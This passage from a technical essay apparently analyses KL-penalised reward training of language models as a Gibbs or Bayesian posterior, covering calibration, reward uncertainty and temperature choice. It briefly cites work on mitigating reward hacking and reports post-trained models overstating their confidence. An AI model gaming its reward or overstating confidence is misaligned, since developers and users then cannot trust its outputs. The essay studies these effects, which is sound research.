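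McAlinn and Takanashi test this by summing exp(−η × loss) over all possible data for each θ. If the total is the same for every θ, dividing exp(−η × loss) by it gives a likelihood, and the update is Bayes' rule. They also state that the total must be constant whenever the update is Bayesian, which is too strong. For example, if a coin lands heads with probability θ, the loss could be minus the log probability of the result, plus log 2 for heads. The log 2 term depends only on the data, so at η = 1 the posterior is the ordinary one, but the total is θ/2 + (1 − θ), which varies with θ. The correct condition, which their proof allows for, is that some weighting of the possible data makes the total constant.

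Passing the test shows that a likelihood exists, but not that it is plausible. In Martin and Syring's example, patients took a treatment, had a measurement such as their change in blood pressure recorded, and reported whether they felt the treatment had worked. The unknown θ is the cutoff on the measurement that best predicts the reports, and the loss is 1 for each patient whose report disagrees with the cutoff. Martin and Syring write that no plausible model has this loss as its negative log-likelihood, but an implausible one does. For each patient, exp(−η × loss) sums to 1 + exp(−η) over the two possible reports, whatever θ is. At η = 1, the update is Bayes' rule for a model in which each report has a 73% probability of agreeing with the cutoff, however far the patient's measurement is from it.

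| | Belief posterior | Decision posterior |
|---|---|---|
| A probability is | a degree of belief about an unknown | a weight in a randomised choice |
| Starting distribution | prior belief | baseline or default choice |
| Weight on the score | fixed by the likelihood | chosen by the analyst |
| Consistency | plans made before learning still look best afterwards | updating in steps agrees with updating at once |
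| Rescaling constant | probability of the data | depends on arbitrary conventions |

In *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) argues that nobody will ever be certain of having the right reward function, and that staying close to human text could prevent a model from acting in ways unthinkable for humans. This is a reason to keep the reference model as a default and penalise departures from it, whether or not its probabilities are beliefs about which responses are good.

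### Which preferences lead to the formula?

If the tilted distribution is a decision, it should be the best choice for someone with reasonable preferences. McAlinn and Takanashi list axioms for such preferences over distributions. The ranking must be complete, transitive and continuous, and a lower expected loss must be better if all else is equal. Updating in steps must give the same result as updating all at once. If two problems have unrelated baselines and their losses add, the best choice in one must not depend on the other.

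They also assume that people rank distributions by expected loss plus a penalty for moving away from the baseline. The penalty must be an f-divergence, which averages a convex function of the ratio between new and baseline probabilities. Keeping problems separate then requires the penalty for two independent problems to equal the sum of their separate penalties. KL divergence has this property because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared ratio and subtracts 1, does not have it, since two separate penalties of 1 combine into a penalty of 3 instead of 2.

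McAlinn and Takanashi conclude that KL is the only f-divergence that adds up in this way, but their proof has a gap, because the forward KL penalty, which averages over the baseline's responses, adds up too. The axioms still exclude it, because they also require the best distribution for two independent problems to split into two independent parts. Under the forward penalty, each response's baseline probability is multiplied by a number proportional to 1/(Λ − r). Suppose two problems each offer rewards of 0 and 1. The multipliers for the four combinations are proportional to 1/Λ, 1/(Λ − 1), 1/(Λ − 1) and 1/(Λ − 2). The best distribution would split only if Λ(Λ − 2) equalled (Λ − 1)², which is impossible. The uniqueness result therefore still holds, but it needs a longer proof, and it does not support training with a forward penalty.

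All these preferences conflict with the standard theory of rational choice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom requires that someone who prefers distribution q to distribution r also prefers a coin flip between q and any third distribution s to a coin flip between r and s. Together with completeness, transitivity and continuity, the axiom implies that the value of a distribution is the average utility of its outcomes. An average cannot exceed its highest value, so putting all the probability on the best outcome is always optimal, and spreading it is equally good only among outcomes tied for best. McAlinn and Takanashi infer that any decision posterior with spread beyond such ties requires preferences that break the independence axiom. The KL penalty breaks the axiom because the penalty isn't an average of fixed utilities.

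In the three-response example, always being helpful earns a higher average reward than the tilted model does, so someone whose preferences the reward fully captured would have no reason to want the tilted model. The forum commenter made this argument informally in the case for always giving the best response. But the argument treats each draw separately. A developer who wants a thousand users to get varied answers has preferences about the whole set of answers, which the average utility of single answers does not capture.

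This problem doesn't arise for belief posteriors, because holding a belief is different from acting on it. A person who thinks the coin is fair with probability 0.53, and who earns a prize for guessing correctly, should guess "fair" every time, but the probability they assign to it remains 0.53.

### What the rescaling constant measures

In the coin example, the rescaling constant is 0.2125, the probability of three heads before any toss. Statisticians compare two models by the ratio of their constants, called a Bayes factor, because the data are evidence for the model under which they were more probable.

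For a decision posterior, the normalizing constant Z has no such meaning. Adding c to every reward multiplies Z by exp(c/β) and leaves the tilted model unchanged. In the three-response example, Z at β = 1 is 2.025, which is too large to be a probability. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers Z to 0.745 without changing the model. McAlinn and Takanashi prove that an analyst can produce any positive ratio between two models' Z values by adding constants to their losses, without changing either posterior. Setting the best available loss to zero in each model removes this freedom, but it also removes the information about how good each model's best option is, which is needed to compare the models.

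Z is still useful for comparing reference models. As the derivation of the optimum showed, β log Z is the highest net score that penalised training can reach. If developers score two reference models with the same reward and β, the one with the higher β log Z offers the better trade-off between reward and divergence, but this is not evidence that either model is true.

### The event that a model is optimal

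Korbak and colleagues supply the missing likelihood by introducing a variable O, which equals 1 if a certain language model is optimal. They set the probability that O = 1, given a response y, to exp(r(y)), and require r(y) ≤ 0 so that this probability is at most 1. Conditioning the reference model on O = 1 by Bayes' rule then gives the tilted distribution. They set β to 1 and note that any other value can be absorbed into the reward.

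The construction satisfies the condition in McAlinn and Takanashi's theorem. The possible data are O = 1, with probability exp(r/β), and O = 0, with the remaining probability, so the probabilities add up to 1 for every response. The reward r can't be positive, because exp(r/β) would then exceed 1. Developers can meet this requirement for any reward with a maximum, at any β, by subtracting the maximum from every reward, which leaves the posterior unchanged.

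Bissiri and Walker derive the same formula, but they hold that exp(−λ × loss) is a probability of the information received only if that information belongs to a known set of possible outcomes. It is doubtful that O meets this condition, since nobody observes O and training never uses the outcome O = 0.

The probabilities are therefore arbitrary. With the highest reward set to zero, the evasive response in the three-response example has a 37% chance of being "optimal" at β = 1 and 1.8% at β = 0.25. At β = 1, subtracting two more points from every reward cuts the chance from 37% to 5% without changing the tilted model. No observation could determine which figure is right. The developer chooses β first and the likelihood follows from it, whereas in ordinary Bayesian inference the likelihood fixes the weight on the data.

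Another difficulty with treating training as a change of belief is that its direction is predictable. A person with coherent beliefs can't expect an observation to move them in a particular direction, because their prior equals the average of the posteriors they might reach, weighted by the chance of reaching each. But a developer knows before training starts that the model will move towards higher rewards. If O = 1 is certain from the start, it carries no information, and Bayes' rule would leave the reference model unchanged.

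In special cases, the update can condition on a real event. Korbak and colleagues mention a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. If a rater labels texts drawn from the reference model, the tilted distribution at β = 1 is the correct belief posterior about which text was drawn, given that the rater passed it. A single rating therefore requires β = 1. At β = 0.1, a text with a 90% chance of passing would get a weight of 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. That is the chance that ten independent raters would all pass it, so using β = 0.1 without ten ratings counts evidence that nobody collected.

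Conditional training, which Korbak's thesis describes, is closer to ordinary conditioning. A scorer labels the text used for pretraining, and the model learns to predict text given its label. Developers then ask for text with the good label. The labels describe actual passages, and some passages don't get the good one. The algebra supports the claim that the ideal result of reward training is a conditional distribution. It doesn't support the stronger hypothesis, which Korbak treats separately, that models trained in practice are best seen as conditional models.

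### What human comparisons are evidence about

Reward training often starts from real observations, which are people's choices between responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probabilities of the two possible choices add up to 1 for every reward function, so the choices have a genuine likelihood with no free weight. Combining this likelihood with a prior over reward functions gives a posterior that represents a belief about the reward function, not about a "true" response.

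For example, suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that people value response 1 one point more than response 2 or one point less. Three people compare the responses and all choose response 1. The likelihoods are 0.73³ and 0.27³, so the developer should now be 95% confident that response 1 is better. The expected reward gap is 0.95 − 0.05, or about 0.9 points. If the reference model gives the two responses equally often, a model tilted by this gap gives response 1 71% of the time at β = 1 and 97% of the time at β = 0.25. The comparisons determine the 95%, but the 71% and 97% also depend on the developer's choice of β.

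There may not even be a single true reward function to have beliefs about. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which annotators agreed on only 68% and 72% of comparisons. Some of that disagreement may be noise around shared preferences, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. But if the annotators want different things, the fitted reward describes a mixture of their preferences that may not match any one annotator's.

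## Which properties of a Gibbs posterior does the tilted model have?

A tilted model may share useful properties of a Gibbs posterior even though its probabilities are not beliefs. Some of these properties follow from the formula alone, while others depend on what the probabilities range over and where the score comes from.

### Learning in steps

A Gibbs posterior is the same whether an analyst uses the data in batches or all at once. The tilted model has this property too. Suppose developers train on a reward r1, make the result the new reference model, and then train on r2 with the same β. Apart from rescaling, the ideal result is

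π0(y) × exp(r1(y)/β) × exp(r2(y)/β) = π0(y) × exp((r1(y) + r2(y))/β).

Training for politeness and then accuracy therefore has the same target as training for both together.

By the same algebra, k rounds on one reward, with the reference reset each time, tilt the model at temperature β/k. In the three-response example, four rounds at β = 1 give exactly the same distribution as one round at β = 0.25. Updating a belief posterior this way would be an error, because it would count the same evidence four times. Counting the three heads four times would raise the probability of the two-headed coin from 0.47 to 0.998 without another toss.

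A decision posterior is not a claim about evidence, so the update can be repeated, but the β in the training code then no longer describes the model. The measured penalty also understates how far the model has moved. The four rounds have divergences of about 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01 nats from their own references, but the final model is 0.45 nats from the original one.

Developers do reset the reference model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes periodically replacing it with a recent copy of the model being trained, because otherwise the penalty grows to dominate training and the model stops improving. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite DeepSeek's training as another example and argue that the methods behind the Kimi models reset the reference implicitly.

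They also prove that resets can change the path of training even when the target is the same. In their example, the original model gives the best response at least one time in six. Gradient ascent with a fixed reference first makes that response exponentially rare, even as average reward rises, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover it. With resets, if each round ends close enough to its target, then on most prompts the best responses stay at least half as likely as they were at the start.

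Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested whether a smaller β can replace resets. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with a stronger reward model standing in for human judges. For a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, no value of β matched the results with resets. The model's summaries beat the reference summaries 78% of the time with resets and 62% without. Since a smaller β has the same optimum as repeated resets, at least one of the two procedures must have missed its optimum. But resets made almost no difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and on a second data set they did about as well as an ordinary penalty, or slightly worse. Developers therefore can't assume that a trained model has the coherence of its target distribution.

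*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) avoids the repeated sharpening by penalising, in each round, distance from both the original reference and the latest model. If the reward for each response is fixed, repeated rounds converge to a single temperature. However, an earlier reward has less influence after each later round, so training on r1 and then r2 is no longer equivalent to training on their sum.

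### Why more comparisons do not sharpen the model

A Gibbs posterior concentrates on the best values as observations accumulate. Martin and Syring rely on this concentration to argue that the posterior is not misleading in large samples.

The tilted model lacks this property. Suppose people value response 1 one point more than response 2, and the reference model gives the two equally often. In the earlier example, three unanimous comparisons made a developer 95% confident that response 1 was better, and the tilted model at β = 1 gave that response 71% of the time. After ten thousand comparisons, the developer would be practically certain, but the estimated reward gap would have risen only from 0.9 to 1, and the tilted model would give that response 73% of the time.

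More comparisons can make the tilted model's distribution less concentrated. A developer who fits the Bradley–Terry model without a prior would infer an infinite reward gap from three unanimous choices of response 1 over response 2, and the tilted model would give only response 1. Once some people chose response 2, the gap would become finite and the tilted model would give both responses.

Additional data therefore correct the reward but do not reduce the influence of the reference model. Developers can only reduce that influence by lowering β, resetting the reference or scaling up the reward.

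### What a single reward number leaves out

A standard reward model returns one number for each response, whether its training data included thousands of similar comparisons or none. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) work out which number to use in the tilt when the reward is uncertain. If the reward has a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and variance σ², there are three candidates.

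| Approach | Reward to use in the tilt |
|---|---|
| Average the training objective over the uncertainty | μ |
| Condition on the invented event that the response is optimal | μ + σ²/(2β) |
| Guard against an unfavourable reward | μ − σ²/(2β) |

The first approach averages the objective, which gives μ because the objective is linear in the reward. The second applies Bayes' rule to Korbak and colleagues' variable O. It averages exp(r/β), which rises more for a reward above the mean than it falls for one equally far below. In the third, an imagined adversary shifts the reward distribution downwards, with a KL penalty on the shift.

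Suppose response A has a known reward of 1, while B has a mean reward of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the reference model produces them equally often and β is 0.25, the average objective makes A 2.2 times as likely as B. Conditioning on optimality makes B 3.3 times as likely as A, and the cautious rule makes A 16 times as likely as B.

The belief and decision interpretations give the same tilted model when the reward is known, but different models when it is uncertain. In the uncertain case, the belief interpretation seems the worse guide because it favours a response merely for having an uncertain reward. This effect comes from the arbitrary likelihood chosen for O. Hahami and colleagues recommend the cautious rule.

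Their rule requires a reward model with accurate uncertainty estimates. One option is to train several reward models and measure the variance of their scores, but with five models the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71%. The models can also share a mistake, which makes the estimated variance too small.

Other researchers compute an approximate posterior over the reward model itself:

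- *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) trains an ordinary reward model, fits a bell curve around some of its trained weights, and subtracts a penalty for the resulting uncertainty in each reward. Fitting a bell curve in this way is called a Laplace approximation.
- *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies the same approximation to about 512 weights in the final layer, and uses the uncertainty to choose which comparisons to request from people.
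- *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) infers a distribution over rewards from a few demonstrations in the prompt.
- Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build each reward from a small number of hidden factors. One distribution describes how strongly a response shows each factor, and another describes how much each factor matters in general. Their training objective has an adjustable weight on divergence from the priors, so unless that weight is 1, this posterior is tempered too.

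These methods partly restore the role of data. Under the cautious rule, more comparisons reduce σ², so a good but unfamiliar response gains probability as evidence about it accumulates.

### Do rewards add up over independent parts?

The preference-based argument for the KL penalty requires that a problem with independent parts can be solved one part at a time. McAlinn and Takanashi warn that when the loss is not a sum over independent parts, coherence no longer uniquely determines the KL penalty. Their examples include global constraints, losses based on rankings, and dependent time series.

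Separate prompts usually meet this condition because the reference model answers each user without seeing other users' prompts, and the total reward is the sum of the individual rewards. The condition fails if the developer also wants answers to vary across users.

The replies in a conversation generally can't be treated as independent. The reference model's second reply depends on its first, and a single rating of the conversation can't be split into a rating for each reply. For example, a patient explanation may be worth much less after the user has asked for brevity than after a confused question.

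Many agent tasks fail as well. Suppose a coding agent writes two functions that must use the same data format, and the reference model chooses format 1 or 2 for each independently, with equal probability. The reward is 1 if the formats match and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.25, the tilted model matches them 98% of the time, although each function still uses each format half the time. The formula handles this dependence well, and the tilt is still the optimum for a KL penalty. But the argument that a coherent developer must use KL instead of some other penalty no longer applies.

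Agents also face outcomes they do not control, such as the result of running a program or writing to a person. Hahami and colleagues can ignore this because adding a token to a text has only one possible result. Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 0.5 and a gamble with an equal chance of 1 or 0. If the reference model takes each action half the time, training that penalises only changes in the agent's choices leaves the two actions equally likely. Tilting the probabilities of complete episodes instead favours the gamble by 3.8 to 1 at β = 0.25, because it also raises the probability that the gamble yields 1. Anyone who applies the posterior formula to an agent's whole history may therefore predict more risk-taking than penalised training is meant to produce.

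### Do the probabilities still express belief?

A model is calibrated if its answers are right as often as its confidence implies, for instance 70% of the time at 70% confidence. Researchers measure both token-level confidence, the probability the model assigns to an answer, and stated confidence, the number or phrase it writes to express how confident it is.

The reward tilt should make token-level confidence too high. Suppose a calibrated model faces many questions that it can't tell apart. Answer A is right for 60% of them and answer B for 40%, and the model gives the answers in those proportions. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The ideal model then gives A 77% of the time at β = 0.25 and 99% of the time at β = 0.05. Giving A more often gets more questions right, but A is still correct for only 60% of them.

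Work from 2022 to 2024 found that base models were fairly well calibrated and that post-training made their calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) recounts these findings and compares base and instruction-tuned versions of six recent open models on multiple-choice questions. Its main measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Post-training raised the average error in token-level confidence from 0.06 to 0.19, and the usual chat format raised it to 0.22. The increase varied widely between models. With the chat format, the error rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for the largest Llama model and from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smaller Gemma model.

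An influential 2023 result suggested asking a post-trained model for its confidence instead, since its stated confidence was better calibrated than its token probabilities. In the 2026 tables, the average error for stated percentages is about 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned ones in chat format. This test was demanding because the models had to rate all four options, including the wrong ones. Presenting an answer as the model's own rather than the user's also raised its stated percentage by an average of 18 points.

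These comparisons combine supervised fine-tuning with reward training, so they don't isolate the effect of the reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) comes closer by training an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Reasoning accuracy improved, but the paper's measure of overconfidence still rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

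*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that a reward for correctness alone does nothing to discourage confident errors. If two responses give the same wrong answer, one with 95% confidence and the other with 40%, they earn the same reward, so the tilt leaves their relative odds the same as in the reference model. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. With that scoring and β = 0.05, if a guess has a 20% chance of being right, the tilt multiplies its odds relative to "I don't know" by about 55.

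Developers can reward honest confidence directly. *CALIBER* (2026) reviews methods that subtract from the reward the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer is right 70% of the time, stating 70% earns the highest average reward. The reference model still affects which number the tilted model states. Stating 95% instead of 70% lowers the average reward by only 0.0625, so if the reference model wrote "95%" ten times as often as "70%", the tilted model at β = 0.05 would still write it 2.9 times as often.

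Improving the starting habits therefore helps. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) first trains a model on confidence targets based partly on how often it solves each question. Starting reinforcement learning from this model improved calibration under all five confidence-aware methods tested, without reducing accuracy. So stated confidence can come closer to belief after reward training, but only if developers reward accurate confidence.

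### Responses, characters and weights

When people call training Bayesian, they may be referring to a posterior over responses, over hypotheses or characters inside the model, or over the network's weights.

| Probabilities range over | Source of evidence | Does evidence accumulate? |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to one prompt | one reward per response | No |
| Tasks or characters | many examples or prompts | Yes |
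| Network weights | all the training data | Yes |

Fan distinguishes the Gibbs posterior over responses from a Bayes posterior over tasks. Given a prompt with several worked examples, an ideal predictor multiplies each possible task's prior probability by the probability of every example under that task. Because each example has a real likelihood, the result is a belief posterior that becomes more certain as examples are added.

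The distinction matters for characters too. Suppose a model is equally likely to write as a careful character, who is right 90% of the time, or a careless one, who is right 60% of the time. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and β is 1. Tilting the responses to one prompt raises the careful character's share for that prompt to 56%. The ideal tilt applies to each prompt separately, so the share on any other prompt depends only on that prompt's own rewards. If training instead adjusted one probability for each character across all prompts, roughly as in the persona selection model, each prompt would multiply the careful character's odds by the same factor, and its share would reach 99% after 20 prompts. The tilt over responses doesn't determine which of these happens, because any connection between prompts comes from the network's weights.

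Singular learning theory describes an ideal learner with a Gibbs posterior over weights, based on the total loss over n observations. Papers in this field usually write β for η, so their β is an inverse temperature.

In a neural network, many different weights can fit the data equally well, and the theory measures how many near-optimal weights surround each solution. Take a network with a single weight between −1 and 1. If its loss is w², only 1% of the possible weights have a loss below 0.0001, but if its loss is w⁴, 10% do. The share shrinks as a power of the permitted loss, 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. This power is the learning coefficient λ, and a smaller λ means a simpler solution in the theory's sense. For large n and η = 1, the negative logarithm of a solution's posterior weight is approximately

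n × average loss + λ × log n.

When two solutions fit equally well, the posterior favours the simpler one, a principle that *Patterning* (2026) calls internal model selection. As n grows, a more complex solution with a lower loss eventually has more posterior mass, because the loss term scales with n and the complexity term only with log n.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, which is how far an agent's average return falls short of the best possible. A simple policy with high regret can be more probable than a better but more complex one until there is enough data. For instance, if their learning coefficients differ by 100 and their regrets by 0.1, the better policy becomes more probable after about 9,100 episodes.

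They tested the idea with a simulated mouse looking for cheese on a grid. In 25 runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and on a random square in the rest. Over the course of training, the mouse typically first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner and took the cheese if it was on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. The average estimated learning coefficient rose from 28 to 126 to 329 over these stages. Stopping training at the second stage would have left an agent that pursued the corner instead of the cheese.

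The small experiment supports the predicted pattern, but the researchers chose settings in which most runs showed all three stages. Their main theorem also assumes that no episode earns more than the best policy would earn on average from the same starting point, which rules out lucky outcomes.

A Gibbs posterior over weights accumulates evidence, and its prior makes little difference once n is large. But in the reward tilt at a fixed β, the reference probabilities never lose their influence. A statistical result that holds for one posterior can therefore not hold for the other, even when both describe the same training run.

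*Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that the theory behind the results about weights is exact for Bayesian learning but not for gradient descent, and Elliott and colleagues leave the relation between the two open. The posterior is also difficult to measure. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), direct sampling failed its convergence checks at inverse temperatures of 100,000 and above, where the posterior should be most concentrated.

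## How should the temperature be chosen?

Bayes' rule has no temperature to choose. In the coin example, each head doubles the odds of the two-headed coin, because a fair coin lands heads half the time. Squaring the likelihoods would multiply the odds by four, which is the right update against a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time. We can't freely choose the power of a likelihood, because changing it amounts to making a different claim about the world.

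Martin and Syring observe that multiplying a loss by a positive constant does not change the value that minimises it. For example, the median income of a city minimises the total distance to people's incomes, whether an economist measures distance in dollars or in thousands of dollars. But at η = 1, the exponent in the Gibbs posterior is a thousand times larger in dollars, so the distribution is far narrower. McAlinn and Takanashi therefore count η as part of the decision the analyst specifies. They ask analysts to report the units of the loss and how they chose η.

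Ordinary Bayesian updating can't determine η either. If all the losses are positive, exp(−η × loss) is largest at η = 0, so a statistician who treated it as a likelihood for η would end up ignoring the data. Statisticians have had to use the data in other ways to choose η.

### Matching the spread to the data

In *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model*, Holmes and Walker (2017) simulated 1,000 counts with a mean of about 3.3 and a variance of about 14.4. They analysed them with a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance equals the mean. Because the counts vary much more than the model allows, ordinary Bayes is overconfident about the mean. In large samples, its 95% intervals would contain the true mean only about 65% of the time.

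Their remedy, information matching, sets η so that a single observation is expected to change the prior as much under the tempered update on the actual data as under ordinary Bayes on data from the fitted model. The method measures this change by the squared slope of the log-likelihood, averaged over the prior. If the model is right, η tends to 1. It falls below 1 when the data vary more than the model predicts and rises above 1 when they vary less.

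For these counts, the formula gives an η of about 0.68 in large samples, which is still too high for accurate intervals. At that value, the 95% intervals would contain the true mean about 74% of the time. Correct coverage requires an η of about 0.23, the mean divided by the variance. Information matching is designed to equalise the expected gain in information, not to give correct coverage.

Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2017), in *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap*, match the spread more directly. Their procedure gives every observation a random weight, finds the θ that minimises the weighted loss, and repeats this many times with new weights. The scatter of the results shows how much the estimate depends on which observations happened to turn up. They then choose η so that the Gibbs posterior carries the same amount of information as this scatter in large samples.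 For a single unknown, the formula is

η = average curvature of the loss / average squared slope of the loss,

with both evaluated at the best-fitting value. It gives 0.23 for the Poisson counts, and it also returns 1 when the loss comes from a correct model. With several unknowns, one number has to match the total information across all of them, so the spread can still be wrong for each one separately.

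Syring and Martin (2015), in *Calibrating general posterior credible regions*, make coverage itself the target. Nobody can draw fresh data from the true population, so they resample the observed data and treat the original estimate as the truth:

1. Start with a guess for η and draw a few hundred data sets, with replacement, from the original observations.
2. Compute the Gibbs posterior and its 95% region for each resampled data set.
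3. Count how many of these regions contain the estimate from the original data.
4. Lower η if the share is below 95%, raise it if the share is above 95%, and repeat with smaller and smaller adjustments.

The search takes a lot of computation because every step requires hundreds of posteriors, although a parallel version took under five seconds on a desktop computer for a regression with 100 observations. The method in *Sequential Gibbs Posteriors with Applications to Principal Component Analysis* (2023) needs less computation because it calculates bootstrap confidence regions once and matches the volume of the posterior's region to theirs.

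A single η can widen or narrow a posterior, but it can't change its shape. Syring and Martin demonstrate this with a model that wrongly treats pairs of related measurements as independent. They selected an η of 0.015, which gave a posterior that matched the correct one for the mean but was too wide for the variance.

Frazier and colleagues avoid the search by changing the loss. They build a new loss from the squared slope of the original loss, divided by the slope's estimated variance. Multiplying the original loss by a constant changes the squared slope and the variance in the same proportion, so the arbitrary scale cancels. An η of 1 then gives correct coverage in large samples.

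### Choosing η by prediction

Misspecification can make ordinary Bayes learn the wrong curve, which is worse than making its intervals too narrow. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, constructed a simple regression in which this happens. A fair coin decides the type of each data point. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1 and y is zero plus noise. On tails, both x and y are zero. The best prediction of y is always zero, and the candidate models are polynomials of degree 0 to 50 that assume the same amount of noise at every x.

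With 100 points, ordinary Bayes produced a wiggly curve and predicted badly. It predicted well when the researchers removed the points at x = 0, even though those points lie exactly on the correct line. Bayes failed on the full data because the noise is uneven but the models have constant noise. When complicated curves agree at x = 0 and disagree elsewhere, their average prediction is narrow at x = 0 and wide elsewhere, which describes uneven noise better than any single curve can. Bayes' rule gives these curves high weight because they describe the data well together, although each alone predicts y poorly.

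SafeBayes, the proposed repair, chooses η by scoring individual draws from the posterior instead of the mixture. For each of a range of η values from 1 downwards, the analyst goes through the data in order, forms the posterior from the observations so far, and records the average loss of a random draw from it on the next observation. The analyst then picks the η with the smallest total loss. In the polynomial example it was about 0.4, and the wiggles disappeared. The usual Bayesian approach, which chooses η by the predictive score of the mixture, gave a value close to 1 and did not remove the wiggles.

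Larger experiments used 50 or 100 candidate variables, of which only 4 mattered. Ordinary Bayes eventually recovered, but it needed far more data with 100 variables than with 50, while SafeBayes was almost unaffected by the extra variables. Grünwald and van Ommen call the set-up "evilly chosen" and do not say how often real data are like this. The example shows that a misspecified Bayesian analysis can stay wrong at any practical sample size, but it does not show that practitioners should routinely lower η.

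### How the methods compare

*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) tests the four main methods on the same simulated problems. The table gives the percentage of 95% regions that contained the true value, with 400 observations per data set.

| Problem | Coverage search | SafeBayes | Information matching | Loss-likelihood bootstrap |
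|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, slightly uneven noise | 95 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Regression, very uneven noise | 95 | 84 | 81 | 69 |
| Regression, heavy-tailed noise | 96 | 96 | 96 | 89 |
| Treatment cutoff, wrong logistic model | 24 | 29 | 23 | 24 |
| Treatment cutoff, Gibbs posterior | 95 | 59 | – | – |

The choice of method hardly matters when the misspecification is mild, but only the coverage search reaches its target when noise is very uneven. The loss-likelihood bootstrap relies on a large-sample formula and did worst with little data. With 100 observations, its average η was 2.45, compared with 0.54 for the coverage search, and its coverage fell to 38%.

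The last two rows use the earlier example of choosing the cutoff that best predicts patients' reports. In the final row, the loss is the number of wrong predictions, and the misspecification is the mildest of three settings. The coverage search chose an average η of 0.29, and SafeBayes chose 0.98. Information matching and the loss-likelihood bootstrap don't apply because they need a loss with a slope, which a count of errors doesn't have.

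SafeBayes can give more accurate estimates than the coverage search. In the most severe setting for the same Gibbs posterior, its estimates of the cutoff had an average squared error of 0.080, compared with the search's 0.187. Wide posteriors cover the truth more often, but their centres can be further from it.

No method of choosing η corrected the logistic model's error. The model places the cutoff in the wrong position, and adjusting η changes the posterior's width but not its centre. More data reduced coverage because the intervals shrank around the wrong value. With the coverage search, coverage fell from 74% at 100 observations to 24% at 400. Changing the loss solved the problem, and the Gibbs posterior with the coverage search had 96% coverage in the same severe setting.

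### When temperature stops mattering

The choice of temperature matters less for prediction than for interval estimation. McLatchie and colleagues prove that in moderate to large samples tempering has no meaningful effect on a posterior's predictions, so searching for the best value is an ill-defined problem. For example, suppose measurements have a known variance of 1 and the prior on their mean is flat. After n measurements, the predicted variance of the next one is 1 + 1/(ηn). Lowering η from 1 to 0.25 raises this variance from 1.25 to 2 after four measurements, but only from 1.001 to 1.004 after a thousand.

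The result depends on the posterior concentrating as observations accumulate. In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, the posterior stays spread over bad curves for a long time, and η matters throughout that time.

The temperature of a tilted model keeps its effect as comparisons accumulate, because the model does not concentrate. In the three-response example, lowering β from 1 to 0.25 cuts the probability of the evasive response from 19% to 1.2% however many comparisons there are, a difference users will notice. The temperature therefore deserves more attention in a reward tilt than in most statistical posteriors, although the statistical literature on choosing a temperature is much more developed.

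### Posteriors sharper than Bayes

Neural networks seemed to need the opposite of SafeBayes. *How Good Is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel et al., 2020) tested posteriors over the weights of image and text classifiers. Predictions averaged over the Bayes posterior were worse than those of a single network trained in the ordinary way, but they improved markedly when the researchers sharpened the posterior by raising both the prior and the likelihood to a power above 1. This became known as the cold posterior effect, and it was awkward for Bayesians because sharpening counts every observation more than once.

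Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the standard bell-curve prior on weights caused the effect. Aitchison attributed it to the way the data were selected. If the makers of an image collection keep a picture only when several annotators agree about it, each label stands for several matching judgements, and the correct likelihood is raised to a power equal to the number of annotators. On this account, the sharper posterior is the result of applying Bayes' rule to all the evidence. In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues sampled network posteriors much more thoroughly for *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* and found little sign of the effect unless training also used altered copies of the images, such as flipped and cropped versions.

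Later the same year, Noci and colleagues tested the three explanations separately in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior in the Cold Posterior Effect*. They found that each factor could produce the effect on its own, so they did not expect a single cause or a simple fix. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues argued that the common element is underfitting, meaning that the Bayes posterior fits even its training data less well than it could. The effect is now best read as a symptom of a prior or likelihood that constrains the network too much, and it does not justify setting η above 1 as a general rule.

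On Aitchison's account, a small β would be justified in the same way only if several independent judgements stood behind each reward.

### The values of β in use

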